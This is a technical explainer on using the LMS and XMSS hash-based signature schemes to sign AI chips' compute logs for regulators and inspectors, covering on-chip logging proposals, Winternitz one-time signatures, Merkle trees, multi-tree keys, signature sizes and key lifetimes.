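# Stateful Hash-Based Signatures (LMS and XMSS) for Long-Lived AI Compute Logs

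## Compute logs and the signatures they need

LMS (the Leighton-Micali Signature system) and XMSS (the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) are digital signature schemes built only from hash functions. No known quantum algorithm threatens them in practice, and US security agencies already accept them for signing firmware, the low-level code that a device loads when it starts. Each key can make only a fixed number of signatures, and the signer must keep an exact record, called the state, of how much of the key it has used, because using the same part twice can let an attacker forge signatures. It is an open question whether an AI chip could stay within that limit and track the state itself while signing logs of its own activity for years in someone else's data centre.

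A compute log is a record, kept by or for an AI chip, of how much and what kind of computation the chip has done. An entry might give the number of arithmetic operations in the past hour, or a fingerprint of what the chip's memory held at a certain moment. The holder is the party that physically has the chip, and it may want the log to be false. The verifier is the party that checks the log, such as a regulator, auditor or treaty inspector.

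Demand for these logs comes from rules that depend on the amount of computation used. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order asked for reports above 10^26 until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer with its own data centre that declares that 80% of its computing power serves users and 20% trains models, while the whole data centre is working on one large training run. Accurate logs from the chips would show that the declaration was false.

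### Proposals for logging on the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an early and detailed design. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses its work, copies the neural network weights in its memory to storage that the holder controls, and computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of them. The timing is random because a holder who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot. The firmware can write the fingerprint to permanent on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, or the chip can sign it, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. Inspectors later pick a sample of chips and ask the holder for the weights behind each fingerprint and an account of the training that produced them. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average,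 which is enough because inspectors need to catch only one chip from a large forbidden run.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that works much like an electricity meter, counting clock cycles or another measure of activity. The chip generates its own key pair, ideally inside a dedicated security module, and outsiders receive the public key before measurement begins. The chip signs its measurements with the private key, so a verifier can tell they came from that device.

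A signature of this kind shows where a number came from but not whether it is right. O'Gara and colleagues note that a cryptographic module fed with corrupted input produces output that nobody can trust. They therefore want meters that the user cannot reset, and monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value when the power is off.

Missing records are a separate problem, because a holder could show a verifier only the harmless records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that each chip issue a certificate for every workload and securely store a count of the certificates it has issued. The verifier asks for a signed count and includes a fresh random number in the request so that the holder cannot replay an old answer. If the chip reports 412 certificates and the holder produces 409, three are missing.

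Petrie and Aarne propose a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip from within a protective enclosure. The logs could stay on the device unless an incident required them, like an aircraft's black box, or pass to regulators after a set delay, once they were no longer commercially sensitive. The features they want in the processor include enough permanent memory for months of logs, a smaller secure memory to detect changes to the larger one, and hardware for public-key cryptography that is "ideally quantum-secure". *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. It suggests that each block could attest to the computations it had allowed, and that together these attestations would form a distributed audit log. If every block kept its own signing key, one chip would contain thousands of signers, each with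 a state to protect.

### What present chips can do

None of this exists in finished form. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, report that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy mechanism for monitoring use. Even Nvidia's H100, a high-end data-centre chip, has no built-in sealed logging, and anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its activity counters. They also expect little help from trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that are supposed to protect code from the machine's own operator. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's versions, and Nvidia's version for the H100 does not cover advanced physical attacks.

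The H100 does have some of the necessary parts. Ansari notes that it has keys fused into it at manufacture, a secure boot process that checks the firmware's signature, and a way to sign statements about its own condition. It lacks a counter and a log that are protected from changes by its user. Ansari classes on-chip metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, with four more years before enough such chips are in use.

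Monfared and colleagues respond to this by doing without trusted hardware. They send the GPU computing puzzles and time the answers, and they call the results heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current from outside the device. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. This is a strong result, but if the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. A sensor beside the chip also produces records that somebody may want to check years later, so the question of how to sign them remains much the same.

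No AI chip is publicly known to sign a usage log with LMS or XMSS, so the claims about logs below are inferred from the standards, experiments on other devices, and proposals like these.

### Hashes, signatures, trees and checkpoints

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, often 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that matches a given output, or two different inputs with the same output. If one digit changes in the log entry "17:00, 3.5 × 10^18 operations", the new hash bears no visible relation to the old one.

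A digital signature is a value that only the owner of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip signs the hash of its 17:00 entry, and a verifier with the chip's public key can confirm that the chip's private key signed exactly that entry. The signature does not prove when the chip signed the entry, because a signer can put any date in a message.

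In a hash chain, each entry is bound to the one before it. Writing e_i for the i-th entry, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, the rule is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i),

so that a change to Monday's entry alters every hash from Monday onwards. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system called AuditableLLM that uses such a chain to record each fine-tuning or "unlearning" step of a language model. A chain on its own gives little protection against the person who keeps the file. A holder can rewrite Monday and recompute everything after it in moments. The chain becomes useful once something fixes its latest hash, either a signature or a copy in other hands.

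A Merkle tree does a similar job with a different shape. It hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and goes on until a single value, the root, remains. For four entries,

root = H( H(H(e_1) ‖ H(e_2)) ‖ H(H(e_3) ‖ H(e_4)) ).

To show that e_3 belongs to the tree, the holder supplies e_3, H(e_4), and the combined hash of the first pair, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. The number of extra hashes grows as the logarithm of the number of entries, from two for four entries to about twenty for a million. An auditor can check one entry without seeing the rest. LMS and XMSS also contain a Merkle tree, but it is built over keys rather than log entries, and a design could use either tree without the other.

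A checkpoint is a signed statement that uses one hash to commit to all log entries so far, including the previous checkpoint. For example, at midnight the chip might sign "day 212, 5,088 entries, root R, previous checkpoint C". *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, had already standardised Merkle commitments, signed roots and checks that one version of a log extends another.

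Checkpoints let a chip sign less often than it logs, which is important for signature schemes with a fixed supply of signatures. It can record thousands of entries an hour and sign only once in that time. However, no signature protects the newest entries until the next checkpoint, so a holder who can reach them can change them.

### Why old records need quantum-resistant signatures

A chip designer who wanted a compact signature scheme today would probably choose one based on elliptic curves. The off-switch design uses such a scheme to check licences, which takes about 9,000 logic gates per block, according to Ansari. These schemes are secure only if it is hard to work out the private key from the public one. Shor's algorithm, known since 1994, would do that quickly on a large enough quantum computer. No such computer is publicly known to exist, and nobody can predict with much confidence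 when one will be built.

Logins and payments avoid this danger if the signature scheme is replaced before a capable quantum computer is switched on, but records may be checked long after they are signed. Suppose a chip signs its checkpoints with an elliptic-curve key in 2027, and the holder gains access to a quantum computer in 2035. The holder can take the chip's public key from the registry that O'Gara and colleagues propose, compute the private key, and sign a new 2027 log that omits the weeks it wants to hide. The new signatures are as valid as the originals, so the verifier cannot tell which log is genuine unless an outside party recorded the original checkpoint's hash at the time, a remedy with its own drawbacks. An accuser with a quantum computer could also fabricate a log that incriminates an honest holder.

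Hash-based signatures avoid this failure. According to the *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures* project summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the security of a properly implemented scheme depends only on the difficulty of finding an input that produces a given hash output, and no known quantum algorithm poses a practical threat to that in the foreseeable future. Grover's algorithm, the best general attack, reduces the search for a 256-bit hash from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far out of reach.

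Another reason to choose a signature scheme early is that a scheme built into a chip's circuitry usually cannot be changed without replacing the chip. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (2025) reports NIST's advice that anyone deploying a system meant to run for ten years or more should adopt quantum-resistant methods now.

None of the proposals discussed here sets a retention period of several years for compute logs. Shavit's inspections cover the past few months, and Petrie and Aarne ask for enough storage for months of logs. Baker and colleagues worry about leaks of training data and users' prompts, so they suggest keeping such material for a short time, "perhaps days", especially when no discrepancy has turned up.

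There are still reasons to plan for one. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved detection software over old logs to find breaches that earlier versions missed, which works only if the logs still exist and are credible. Hashes and operation counts are also small and reveal little, so a holder could delete the sensitive data and keep the signed checkpoints. The hash of a deleted snapshot proves less, since nobody can then reproduce the snapshot, but the counts keep their meaning. O'Gara and colleagues assume that chips have a working life of around three years, while Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years before a newer generation pushes an older one out of frontier development, after which the older chips can still be used elsewhere.

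The sections below therefore use five and ten years as working assumptions for how long a log must stay credible and, cautiously, for how long one chip keeps signing. Five years covers a typical service life and leaves some time for an audit. Ten years allows for the chip's reuse in a less demanding data centre, or for a dispute that arises late.

### Firmware signing and its reverse

LMS and XMSS owe their official standing largely to US government bodies. NIST approved both in October 2020 in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, usually called SP 800-208 (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020). It requires key generation and signing to take place in hardware cryptographic modules that do not let secret key material out, and it considers the schemes most appropriate where the use of the private key "may be carefully controlled". The National Security Agency (NSA) then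 included them in CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for national security systems. Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Hash-Based Signatures*, an Internet Engineering Task Force guidance document, that the NSA allows the two schemes for specific purposes such as signing firmware and software.

Stateful hash-based signatures suit firmware well. A vendor who signs one release a week for twenty years makes about 1,040 signatures. The vendor can keep the signing machine in a locked room and, if anyone doubts its state, delay the release to investigate. The devices that check the signatures need no state. The first code to check them is often in read-only memory that nobody can update after manufacture, so the vendor has to choose a scheme that will stay secure for the device's lifetime. That is a good reason to accept some inconvenience for security that depends only on a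 hash function.

A compute log turns most of this round. The AI chip, which in firmware signing only checks signatures, would now make them.

| | Firmware signing | Log signing |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | One or a few guarded machines | Every monitored chip |
| Signatures per key | About 52 a year, with weekly releases | About 8,760 a year, with hourly checkpoints |
| Party in control of the signer's surroundings | A vendor who needs the signatures to hold | A holder who may want them to fail |
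| Verifiers | Very many devices, at installation or start-up | A few inspectors, perhaps years later |
| If signing stops | The release waits | The chip works unlogged, or stops working |

Scale is the lesser difficulty. A chip that signs a checkpoint every hour would produce about 87,600 signatures over ten years, which a large enough key can handle. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 100,000 separate states to keep correct, but each chip would manage its own state without coordinating with the others.

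The holder's interests are harder to deal with, because a vendor who loses track of a signing key's state damages its own product, while a holder may gain from the same mishap, particularly if it looks like an accident. Shavit models the party under inspection as a "covert" adversary, one who will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party could arrange a power cut at an unlucky moment, and O'Gara and colleagues warn designers of monotonic counters about deliberately timed power loss. After a key has failed, a holder confronted with an incriminating log could also argue that the key was no longer safe and that anyone might have forged the entries.

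The owner's physical possession of the signing hardware makes this worse. SP 800-208 relies on hardware modules to prevent keys from leaking through error or misconduct in an organisation that generally wants to protect them. In log signing, the same kind of hardware would have to resist attacks by its owner, in the owner's building, for years. Shavit takes it as generally understood among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation features, and so relies on later inspections to find the damage that most such attacks leave.

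One advantage of the reversal is that a log-signing chip has less need of a key backup. Firmware vendors worry about losing a signing key when a module breaks, because devices in the field trust that key and may accept no other. Complaints about the ban on exporting keys have led NIST to work on a revision of SP 800-208 that would permit export with safeguards. When a log-signing chip fails, it has nothing more to log, its public key can still be used to check the old checkpoints, and its replacement can start with a new key. A designer could therefore forbid key export entirely and lose little, which would remove one way of ending up with two copies of a state.

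Wiggers and colleagues advise most applications to use stateless quantum-resistant schemes instead. They reserve LMS and XMSS for cases where the alternatives are too slow or too large and where the signer works under "very tight control". For firmware, people and procedures supply much of that control. An AI chip in a holder's data centre may have nobody around it whom the verifier trusts, so the control has to come from the hardware itself, starting with the counter that records which parts of the key have been used.

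## How LMS and XMSS sign a message

An LMS or XMSS private key is a numbered collection of one-time keys, each of which can safely sign a single message. The signer uses them in order, and its counter holds the index of the next unused one. A hash tree joins the one-time keys, so a verifier can check a signature from any of them with the same short public key. *Leighton-Micali Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, Curcio and Fluhrer, 2019) describes LMS in full, and *XMSS* (Huelsing, Butin and colleagues, 2018) does the same for XMSS. Engineers usually call these documents RFC 8554 and RFC 8391.

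### The Winternitz one-time signature

Both schemes use a variant of the Winternitz one-time signature. A one-time key starts as a list of random secret values, typically 256 bits each. The signer hashes each secret, then hashes the result, and so on for a total of W − 1 hashes, where W is the Winternitz base, commonly 16 or 256. This gives a chain of W values, from the secret at position 0 to the last hash at position W − 1. These chains are separate from the chain that links log entries together. The signer then hashes the last values of all the chains together to get the one-time public key.

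Anyone who knows the value at one position can compute every later value by hashing, but computing an earlier one would require inverting the hash function, which is infeasible.

To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a digest and writes the digest as a row of digits in base W. Each digit has its own chain. If the digit is k, the signature includes the value at position k of that chain. Writing x for the secret start and H^k for k applications of the hash function, the signer releases

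s = H^k(x),

and the verifier, who can compute the digest and so knows k, finishes the chain:

H^(W−1−k)(s) = H^(W−1)(x).

The verifier does this for every chain, hashes the ends together, and compares the result with the one-time public key.

The digits alone would not be safe. If W is 4 and a signature reveals position 1 of a chain, an attacker can hash that value once or twice more and change the digit to 2 or 3. Any digest whose digits were all at least as large as the original ones would be open to forgery. The signer therefore computes a checksum over the message digits d_i,

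checksum = Σ (W − 1 − d_i),

writes it in base W as well, and signs the checksum digits with extra chains of their own.

Raising a message digit lowers the checksum. Fluhrer (2023), in *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures*, explains why this stops an attacker from signing a different digest using only values it can reach by hashing forwards. Each message digit must stay the same or rise, and at least one must rise, so the new checksum is smaller than the old one. At least one checksum digit must therefore be lower than before, and the attacker would have to run that digit's chain backwards.

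At full size, a 256-bit digest in base 16 has 64 digits. The largest possible checksum is 64 × 15 = 960, which takes three more digits, so a one-time key has 67 chains. Computing every chain in full takes 67 × 15 = 1,005 hashes. Signing takes about half as many on average, and the verifier computes the rest.

### A toy key with four chains

A key with W = 4 and two message digits is small enough to check by hand. The largest checksum is 3 + 3 = 6, which is (1,2) in base 4, so the key needs two checksum digits and four chains in all, labelled A, B, C and D. Chain A starts at the secret value a_0, its first hash is a_1, and it ends at a_3. The other chains use the same notation. The one-time public key is H(a_3 ‖ b_3 ‖ c_3 ‖ d_3).

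Suppose the message has the digest (0,3). Its checksum is (3 − 0) + (3 − 3) = 3, which in base 4 is (0,3). The signer has to reveal positions 0, 3, 0 and 3, so the signature is

a_0, b_3, c_0, d_3.

The verifier hashes a_0 and c_0 three times each, leaves b_3 and d_3 as they are, and recovers the public key.

This signature gives a lot away. It exposes the secret starts of chains A and C, so an attacker now knows every value on both. On chains B and D the attacker knows only the ends. That is still enough protection. To sign another digest, the attacker has to keep the second message digit at 3, since b_0, b_1 and b_2 are out of reach, and this rules out twelve of the sixteen possible digests. Four remain:

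| Digest | Checksum | Values needed | Can the attacker supply them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | 3, written (0,3) | a_0, b_3, c_0, d_3 | Yes, this is the digest already signed |
| (1,3) | 2, written (0,2) | a_1, b_3, c_0, d_2 | No, d_2 comes before d_3 |
| (2,3) | 1, written (0,1) | a_2, b_3, c_0, d_1 | No, d_1 comes before d_3 |
| (3,3) | 0, written (0,0) | a_3, b_3, c_0, d_0 | No, d_0 comes before d_3 |

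Without chains C and D, the attacker could have signed (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3) at once.

The checksum still prevents a forgery when one of its digits rises, as long as another falls. The digest (2,0) has checksum 4, written (1,0), and the digest (3,0) has checksum 3, written (0,3). An attacker with a signature on (2,0) who wants one on (3,0) can move forwards on chain A from position 2 to 3 and on chain D from 0 to 3, but would also have to move backwards on chain C from 1 to 0.

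This argument holds only if the attacker has just one signature from the key, because a second signature on a different digest may reveal an earlier value on chain B or D.

### Many one-time keys under one root

LMS and XMSS use a Merkle tree of height h so that a verifier doesn't have to store a separate public key for every checkpoint a chip will sign. The tree is built like the one over log entries, except that its 2^h leaves are hashes of the one-time public keys. The root is the main part of the long-term public key. In practice, the signer derives the one-time keys from a short secret seed and recreates each one when needed.

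Suppose a chip has a key of height 3, which gives it eight one-time keys with indexes 0 to 7, and it signs its third checkpoint with index 2. The signature has four parts:

- the index, 2;
- the randomizer, a value that the signer mixes into the hash of the checkpoint;
- the one-time signature, with one value from each chain;
- the authentication path, a list of the h tree nodes that the verifier needs to climb from the leaf to the root.

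The one-time public key, K, is not in this list because the verifier can compute a candidate for it. To do so, the verifier hashes the checkpoint with the randomizer, works out the message and checksum digits, and finishes every hash chain.

McGrew and colleagues number the tree nodes so that the root is 1 and the children of node N are 2N and 2N + 1. The leaves of this small tree are then nodes 8 to 15, and index 2 belongs to node 10. The authentication path consists of nodes 11, 4 and 3, each of which is the neighbour of a node on the way up. Leaving out some labels that the standards add to each hash, the verifier computes

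N_10 = H(K)
N_5 = H(N_10 ‖ N_11)
N_2 = H(N_4 ‖ N_5)
N_1 = H(N_2 ‖ N_3)

and accepts the signature if N_1 equals the root in the public key. The index determines whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right. It also enters the hash of the message and the hashes in the chains, so a holder cannot take a finished signature and relabel it with another index.

An attacker could easily make its own one-time key and sign a false checkpoint with it. To get the signature accepted, it would also need an authentication path from its own leaf to the chip's root. To build that path, it would have to find a different input to some hash in the tree that gives the same output as the genuine input (a "second preimage"), which is infeasible.

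For an XMSS key of height 20, Huelsing and colleagues count about 1.27 billion hash calls to generate the key, at most 11,455 to make a signature, and 1,159 to verify one. Key generation takes so many calls because the signer has to compute every leaf to learn the root, but a chip would do it only once. The signing figure assumes that the signer uses a known method to update the authentication path a little at a time. A signer can also store the whole tree and copy out the nodes it needs, or store nothing and recompute them, which is very slow. McGrew and colleagues point out that the inner nodes don't need to be secret. A chip could therefore cache them in ordinary memory, where a holder who altered them would only produce signatures that fail verification.

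### The randomizer

The randomizer protects against someone who can influence what the signer signs. Without it, that person could find two messages with the same digest, one harmless and one useful to them, ask the signer to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other. For a 256-bit hash, finding any two messages that collide takes about 2^128 attempts, compared with about 2^256 to match the digest of a given message.

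The signer prevents this search from working by putting an unpredictable value, the randomizer, in front of the message before hashing it. Cooper and colleagues explain that an outsider would have to predict the randomizer to find a useful collision. The signer publishes the randomizer in the signature, when the outsider can no longer choose the message.

The holder decides what the chip runs and so has some influence over the log entries. The randomizer is used only in the final hash, which the chip signs. The checkpoint contains the hash of all the log entries, so if a holder could find two sets of entries with the same hash, one signature would be valid for both. The log's hash function therefore has to resist collisions without help from the signature scheme.

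The randomizer also gives no protection against the signer, who chooses it. A signer can look for two checkpoints and two randomizers that produce the same digest, hand over one checkpoint, and later swap in the other. This takes about 2^128 attempts with a 256-bit hash but only 2^96 with the 192-bit versions that Cooper and colleagues also approve. They consider 2^96 possibly within reach of a signer with an extremely large amount of computing power. The operator of a large AI data centre comes closer to that description than most signers, but would first have to gain control of the chip's signing process. Even so, the need to guard against the log's own holder is a good reason to use 256-bit hashes, despite the larger signatures.

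Under SP 800-208, an LMS signer chooses the randomizer at random for each signature. An XMSS signer derives it from a secret key and the index, so the same index always gives the same randomizer.

This matters if a chip loses power and then signs the same checkpoint again with the same index. In XMSS, the digest stays the same, so the chip produces the same signature and reveals nothing new. In LMS, the new randomizer changes the digest, so the chip has used the same one-time key to sign two different digests. SP 800-208 forbids using a one-time key twice in either scheme, but this mistake does less harm in XMSS.

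### Trees that sign other trees

A single tall tree takes a long time to generate. McGrew and colleagues measured 1.5 hours for an LMS tree of height 25 with W = 256 on a 3.3 GHz server processor. When they split the same total height into two levels, with an upper tree of height 15 and lower trees of height 10, the key was ready in six seconds.

In a multi-tree scheme, the signer uses one-time keys in the upper trees to sign the roots of the trees below, and only keys in the lowest trees to sign messages. The signer can publish its public key as soon as it has generated the top tree, and it generates lower trees as needed. When it has used every key in a lower tree, it generates another and signs the new root with the next key of the tree above. The LMS version is the Hierarchical Signature System (HSS), and the XMSS version is XMSS^MT.

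A signature from a two-level key includes the lower tree's signature on the message and the upper tree's signature on the lower tree's root. The verifier computes the lower root from the message and the lower tree's signature. It then treats that root as a signed message and uses the upper tree's signature to compute the top root, the only root it has to know in advance. Each extra level adds a one-time signature and an authentication path, which makes signatures larger and verification slower.

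HSS ties its trees together more loosely than XMSS^MT does. In HSS, each lower tree is an ordinary LMS key with its own random identifier, and the tree above signs its public key as it would sign any message. The levels may have different heights, and any unused key in the upper tree can sign any new lower tree. In XMSS^MT, all trees have the same height, and the upper tree signs the lower root without hashing it again. Each lower tree also has a fixed position, which is an input to every hash inside it. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the upper and lower trees are on separate devices and a glitch makes the upper device skip an index, the lower tree no longer matches its position and the signer has to generate it again. Separate devices can run HSS with unmodified LMS software, while XMSS^MT needs adapted versions of the key-generation and signing algorithms.

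Multi-trees also create a new way to misuse a one-time key. Huelsing and colleagues' example algorithm for XMSS^MT recomputes the lower root and signs it again for every message. This is harmless if the root is the same each time, but if an attacker disturbs the chip during the calculation, the chip may sign a corrupted root with the same upper key it used for the correct one. Cooper and colleagues therefore require the signer to sign each root only once and store the signature. This rule would matter more for a chip in its holder's building than for most devices, because the holder can interfere with its power supply.

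### Where LMS and XMSS differ

| | LMS | XMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each hash | A position label, then the value | A key derived from the position, then the value combined with a mask |
| From chain ends to leaf | All ends hashed together, then one leaf hash | A small tree of pairwise hashes |
| Approved values of W | 2, 4, 16, 256 | 16 |
| Approved heights of a single tree | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 10, 16, 20 |
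| Multi-tree | Up to 8 levels, with a height for each level | Total height 20, 40 or 60, in 2 to 12 equal layers |
| Randomizer under SP 800-208 | Fresh random value | Derived from a secret key and the index |

LMS and XMSS differ mainly in what goes into each hash. If each hash took only the chain value as input, an attacker could compare one guess with every chain of every key at once. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a key of height 20 and W = 16, would contain about 10^14 chain steps, so the attacker's work could shrink by a factor of up to 2^47. Both schemes prevent this by making each hash depend on its position, so a guess is useful against practically only one target.

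At each step in a chain, LMS puts a label in front of the current value and hashes the two together. The label contains the key's identifier, the index of the one-time key, the number of the chain and the step within the chain. XMSS hashes a public seed with the position to obtain a key, then hashes the seed again with a slightly different position to obtain a mask. It combines the chain value with the mask by bitwise exclusive-or and hashes the result with the key. Each step takes one hash in LMS and three in XMSS.

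McGrew and colleagues estimate that LMS is roughly four times as fast as XMSS with SHA-256, the most common hash function in both. SHA-256 processes its input in blocks, and they count one block operation per chain step in LMS and four in XMSS. They designed the LMS specification, so they have an interest in the comparison, but independent measurements show an even larger gap. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* reports 0.71 million processor cycles to verify an LMS signature at height 20 and W = 16, and 4.63 million for XMSS, a ratio of 6.5. McGrew and colleagues seem to assume that the program processes the unchanging first block of certain inputs once and saves the result. Without that shortcut, each XMSS step takes six block operations, which may explain most of the difference between their estimate and the measured ratio.

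The gap matters little for compute logs. A chip that signs one checkpoint an hour has far more time than it needs with either scheme. Verifying every hourly checkpoint from 100,000 chips over ten years would mean checking about 8.8 billion signatures. On one 3 GHz processor core, this would take about 24 days with LMS and 157 days with XMSS. A server with 64 cores would finish in hours with LMS and a few days with XMSS. An auditor could also check far fewer signatures, because each checkpoint commits to the ones before it.

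LMS gives the designer more freedom in choosing W. A larger W means fewer chains and shorter signatures, but each chain takes longer to compute. With W = 256, LMS verification at height 20 took 6.82 million cycles in the same benchmark, more than XMSS needs with W = 16. Huelsing and colleagues left larger values out of XMSS because the size savings become less significant and W = 16 simplifies some of the programming. They also allow W = 4 but define no parameter set for it.

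XMSS documents use w for the base W, while LMS documents use w for the number of bits in a digit. An LMS key with w = 4 therefore corresponds to an XMSS key with w = 16.

SP 800-208 allows both schemes to use two families of hash function, SHA-256 and SHAKE256, each with outputs of 256 or 192 bits. *Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2025) has since extended the LMS specification with parameter sets that use other hash functions, and some of these sets give much smaller signatures.

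### What the security proofs assume

Cryptographers have proved for both LMS and XMSS that an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of its choice still cannot forge a signature on a new one, even with a quantum computer. Any such proof must assume something about the hash function. A common assumption is the random oracle model, which treats the function as a huge table of truly random outputs that anyone can look up. No real hash function works this way, so a proof that relies less on the model is more convincing, other things being equal.

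The LMS proof treats the core of the hash function as a random oracle throughout. For the chains and the tree, the proof for the current version of XMSS relies on the weaker assumption that nobody can find second preimages, even with many targets. It uses a random oracle only for the masks and the randomized hashing of messages. It needs one for the masks because they come from a public seed, and the usual guarantees for pseudorandom functions apply only when the seed is secret. The proof for an earlier version of XMSS used no random oracles.

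This gives XMSS a slight theoretical advantage, which partly explains its extra hashing. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two sets of assumptions deserve "essentially equal confidence" and that designers should choose on other grounds, such as efficiency. McGrew and colleagues cite a bound for LMS that supports this view. An attacker who targets up to 2^64 keys and performs up to 2^120 hash operations has less than one chance in 2^129 of forging even one signature. No plausible number of AI chips would need close to 2^64 keys.

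The proofs assume that the signer never uses a one-time key for two different messages. Both schemes depend equally on this assumption, which is much easier to break than the hash function when the signer is a chip in a holder's data centre.

### What the verifier and the signer must keep

A verifier needs only the public key, which is 60 bytes long for LMS and 68 for XMSS with 256-bit hashes. It contains the root, a public identifier or seed, and codes that specify the parameters. The verifier can check signatures in any order, even years after the chip made them. It does not need to contact the chip or update anything afterwards. A valid signature does not show whether the chip has used the same index elsewhere, so the verifier has to compare signatures to find out.

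The signer must keep the secret seed confidential, and in XMSS also the secret key that produces the randomizers. With a multi-tree key, it also needs the secrets of the lower trees currently in use and the signatures on their roots. These signatures are not secret, so the chip can keep them in outside storage.

Unlike the seed, the counter does not need to be secret, because every signature reveals its index. The signer must keep the counter accurate, and it changes with every signature, whereas the seed of a single-tree key stays the same for the key's whole life. A manufacturer could fix such a seed in the chip permanently, but the counter needs rewritable memory that survives a loss of power. Under SP 800-208, the signing module must store the increased index in that memory before it releases the signature or accepts another request.

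## Signature size and how many signatures a key can make

Each time a chip advances its counter, it uses up one of a fixed number of signatures. The designer sets that number by choosing the height of the tree, which also affects the length of every signature and the time the chip needs to generate its key. A log that signs one checkpoint a minute stays well within the approved limits, but a log that signs every entry can run out of signatures in weeks.

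### How long a signature is

An LMS signature contains one hash for each chain, one for each level of the tree, and a randomizer of the same length. Another 12 bytes hold the index and two codes that identify the parameters. With n bytes per hash, p chains and a tree of height h, the length in bytes is

12 + n(p + 1 + h).

XMSS needs only 4 bytes for its index, so the length is

4 + n(p + 1 + h).

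With a 256-bit hash (32 bytes), the one-time key has 34 chains when W = 256 and 67 when W = 16. With a 192-bit hash (24 bytes), it has 26 and 51 chains, respectively.

A signature from an LMS key of height 25 with W = 256 and 256-bit hashes is 1,932 bytes long, with 1,088 bytes for the chains, 800 for the authentication path, 32 for the randomizer and 12 for the remaining fields. One more level would add 32 bytes and double the number of signatures the key can make. Going from height 20 to height 25 makes each signature 9% longer and lets the key make 32 times as many.

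A two-level HSS signature contains two LMS signatures, the lower tree's public key of 24 + n bytes, and a 4-byte field that gives the number of lower levels. For XMSS^MT with d layers and total height h, Huelsing and colleagues give the length as

⌈h/8⌉ + n(1 + h + dp),

where the first term is h/8 rounded up to a whole number. These formulas produce the following sizes in bytes:

| Key | Capacity | 256-bit hash | 192-bit hash |
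|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, height 20, W = 256 | 2^20 | 1,772 | 1,140 |
| LMS, height 25, W = 256 | 2^25 | 1,932 | 1,260 |
| LMS, height 20, W = 16 | 2^20 | 2,828 | 1,740 |
| LMS, height 25, W = 16 | 2^25 | 2,988 | 1,860 |
| XMSS, height 20, W = 16 | 2^20 | 2,820 | 1,732 |
| HSS, height 15 over height 10, W = 256 | 2^25 | 3,124 | 1,972 |
| HSS, height 15 over height 15, W = 256 | 2^30 | 3,284 | 2,092 |
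| XMSS^MT, two layers of height 10 | 2^20 | 4,963 | 2,955 |
| XMSS^MT, two layers of height 20 | 2^40 | 5,605 | 3,437 |

Published figures sometimes differ slightly from these. Fluhrer and Dang list 1,776 bytes for the first row because they treat a single tree as an HSS key with one level, which adds the 4-byte field. The two-level sizes in the original LMS specification are all 48 bytes too large. According to a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023), the likely cause is an early draft in which a key's identifier was 64 bytes instead of 16.

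Fluhrer and Dang find that 192-bit hashes shorten signatures by 35–40% and reduce the work of signing with SHA-256 by about 20%. For one checkpoint a minute over five years, they would save about 1.8 GB per chip with a tree of height 25. That saving is too small to justify the higher risk of collisions, so the figures below assume 256-bit hashes.

### From capacity to years

Signing one checkpoint a minute uses about 526,000 signatures a year. The table shows how long different keys last at this rate and at three others.

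| Signing rate | 2^20 signatures | 2^25 signatures | 2^30 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 120 years | 3,830 years | Over 100,000 years |
| One a minute | 2 years | 64 years | 2,040 years |
| One a second | 12 days | 13 months | 34 years |
| Ten a second | 29 hours | 39 days | 3.4 years |

A designer can also work out the shortest safe interval between signatures from the required lifetime. A key that must last ten years can sign about once every ten seconds if it has 2^25 signatures, or about once every five minutes if it has 2^20.

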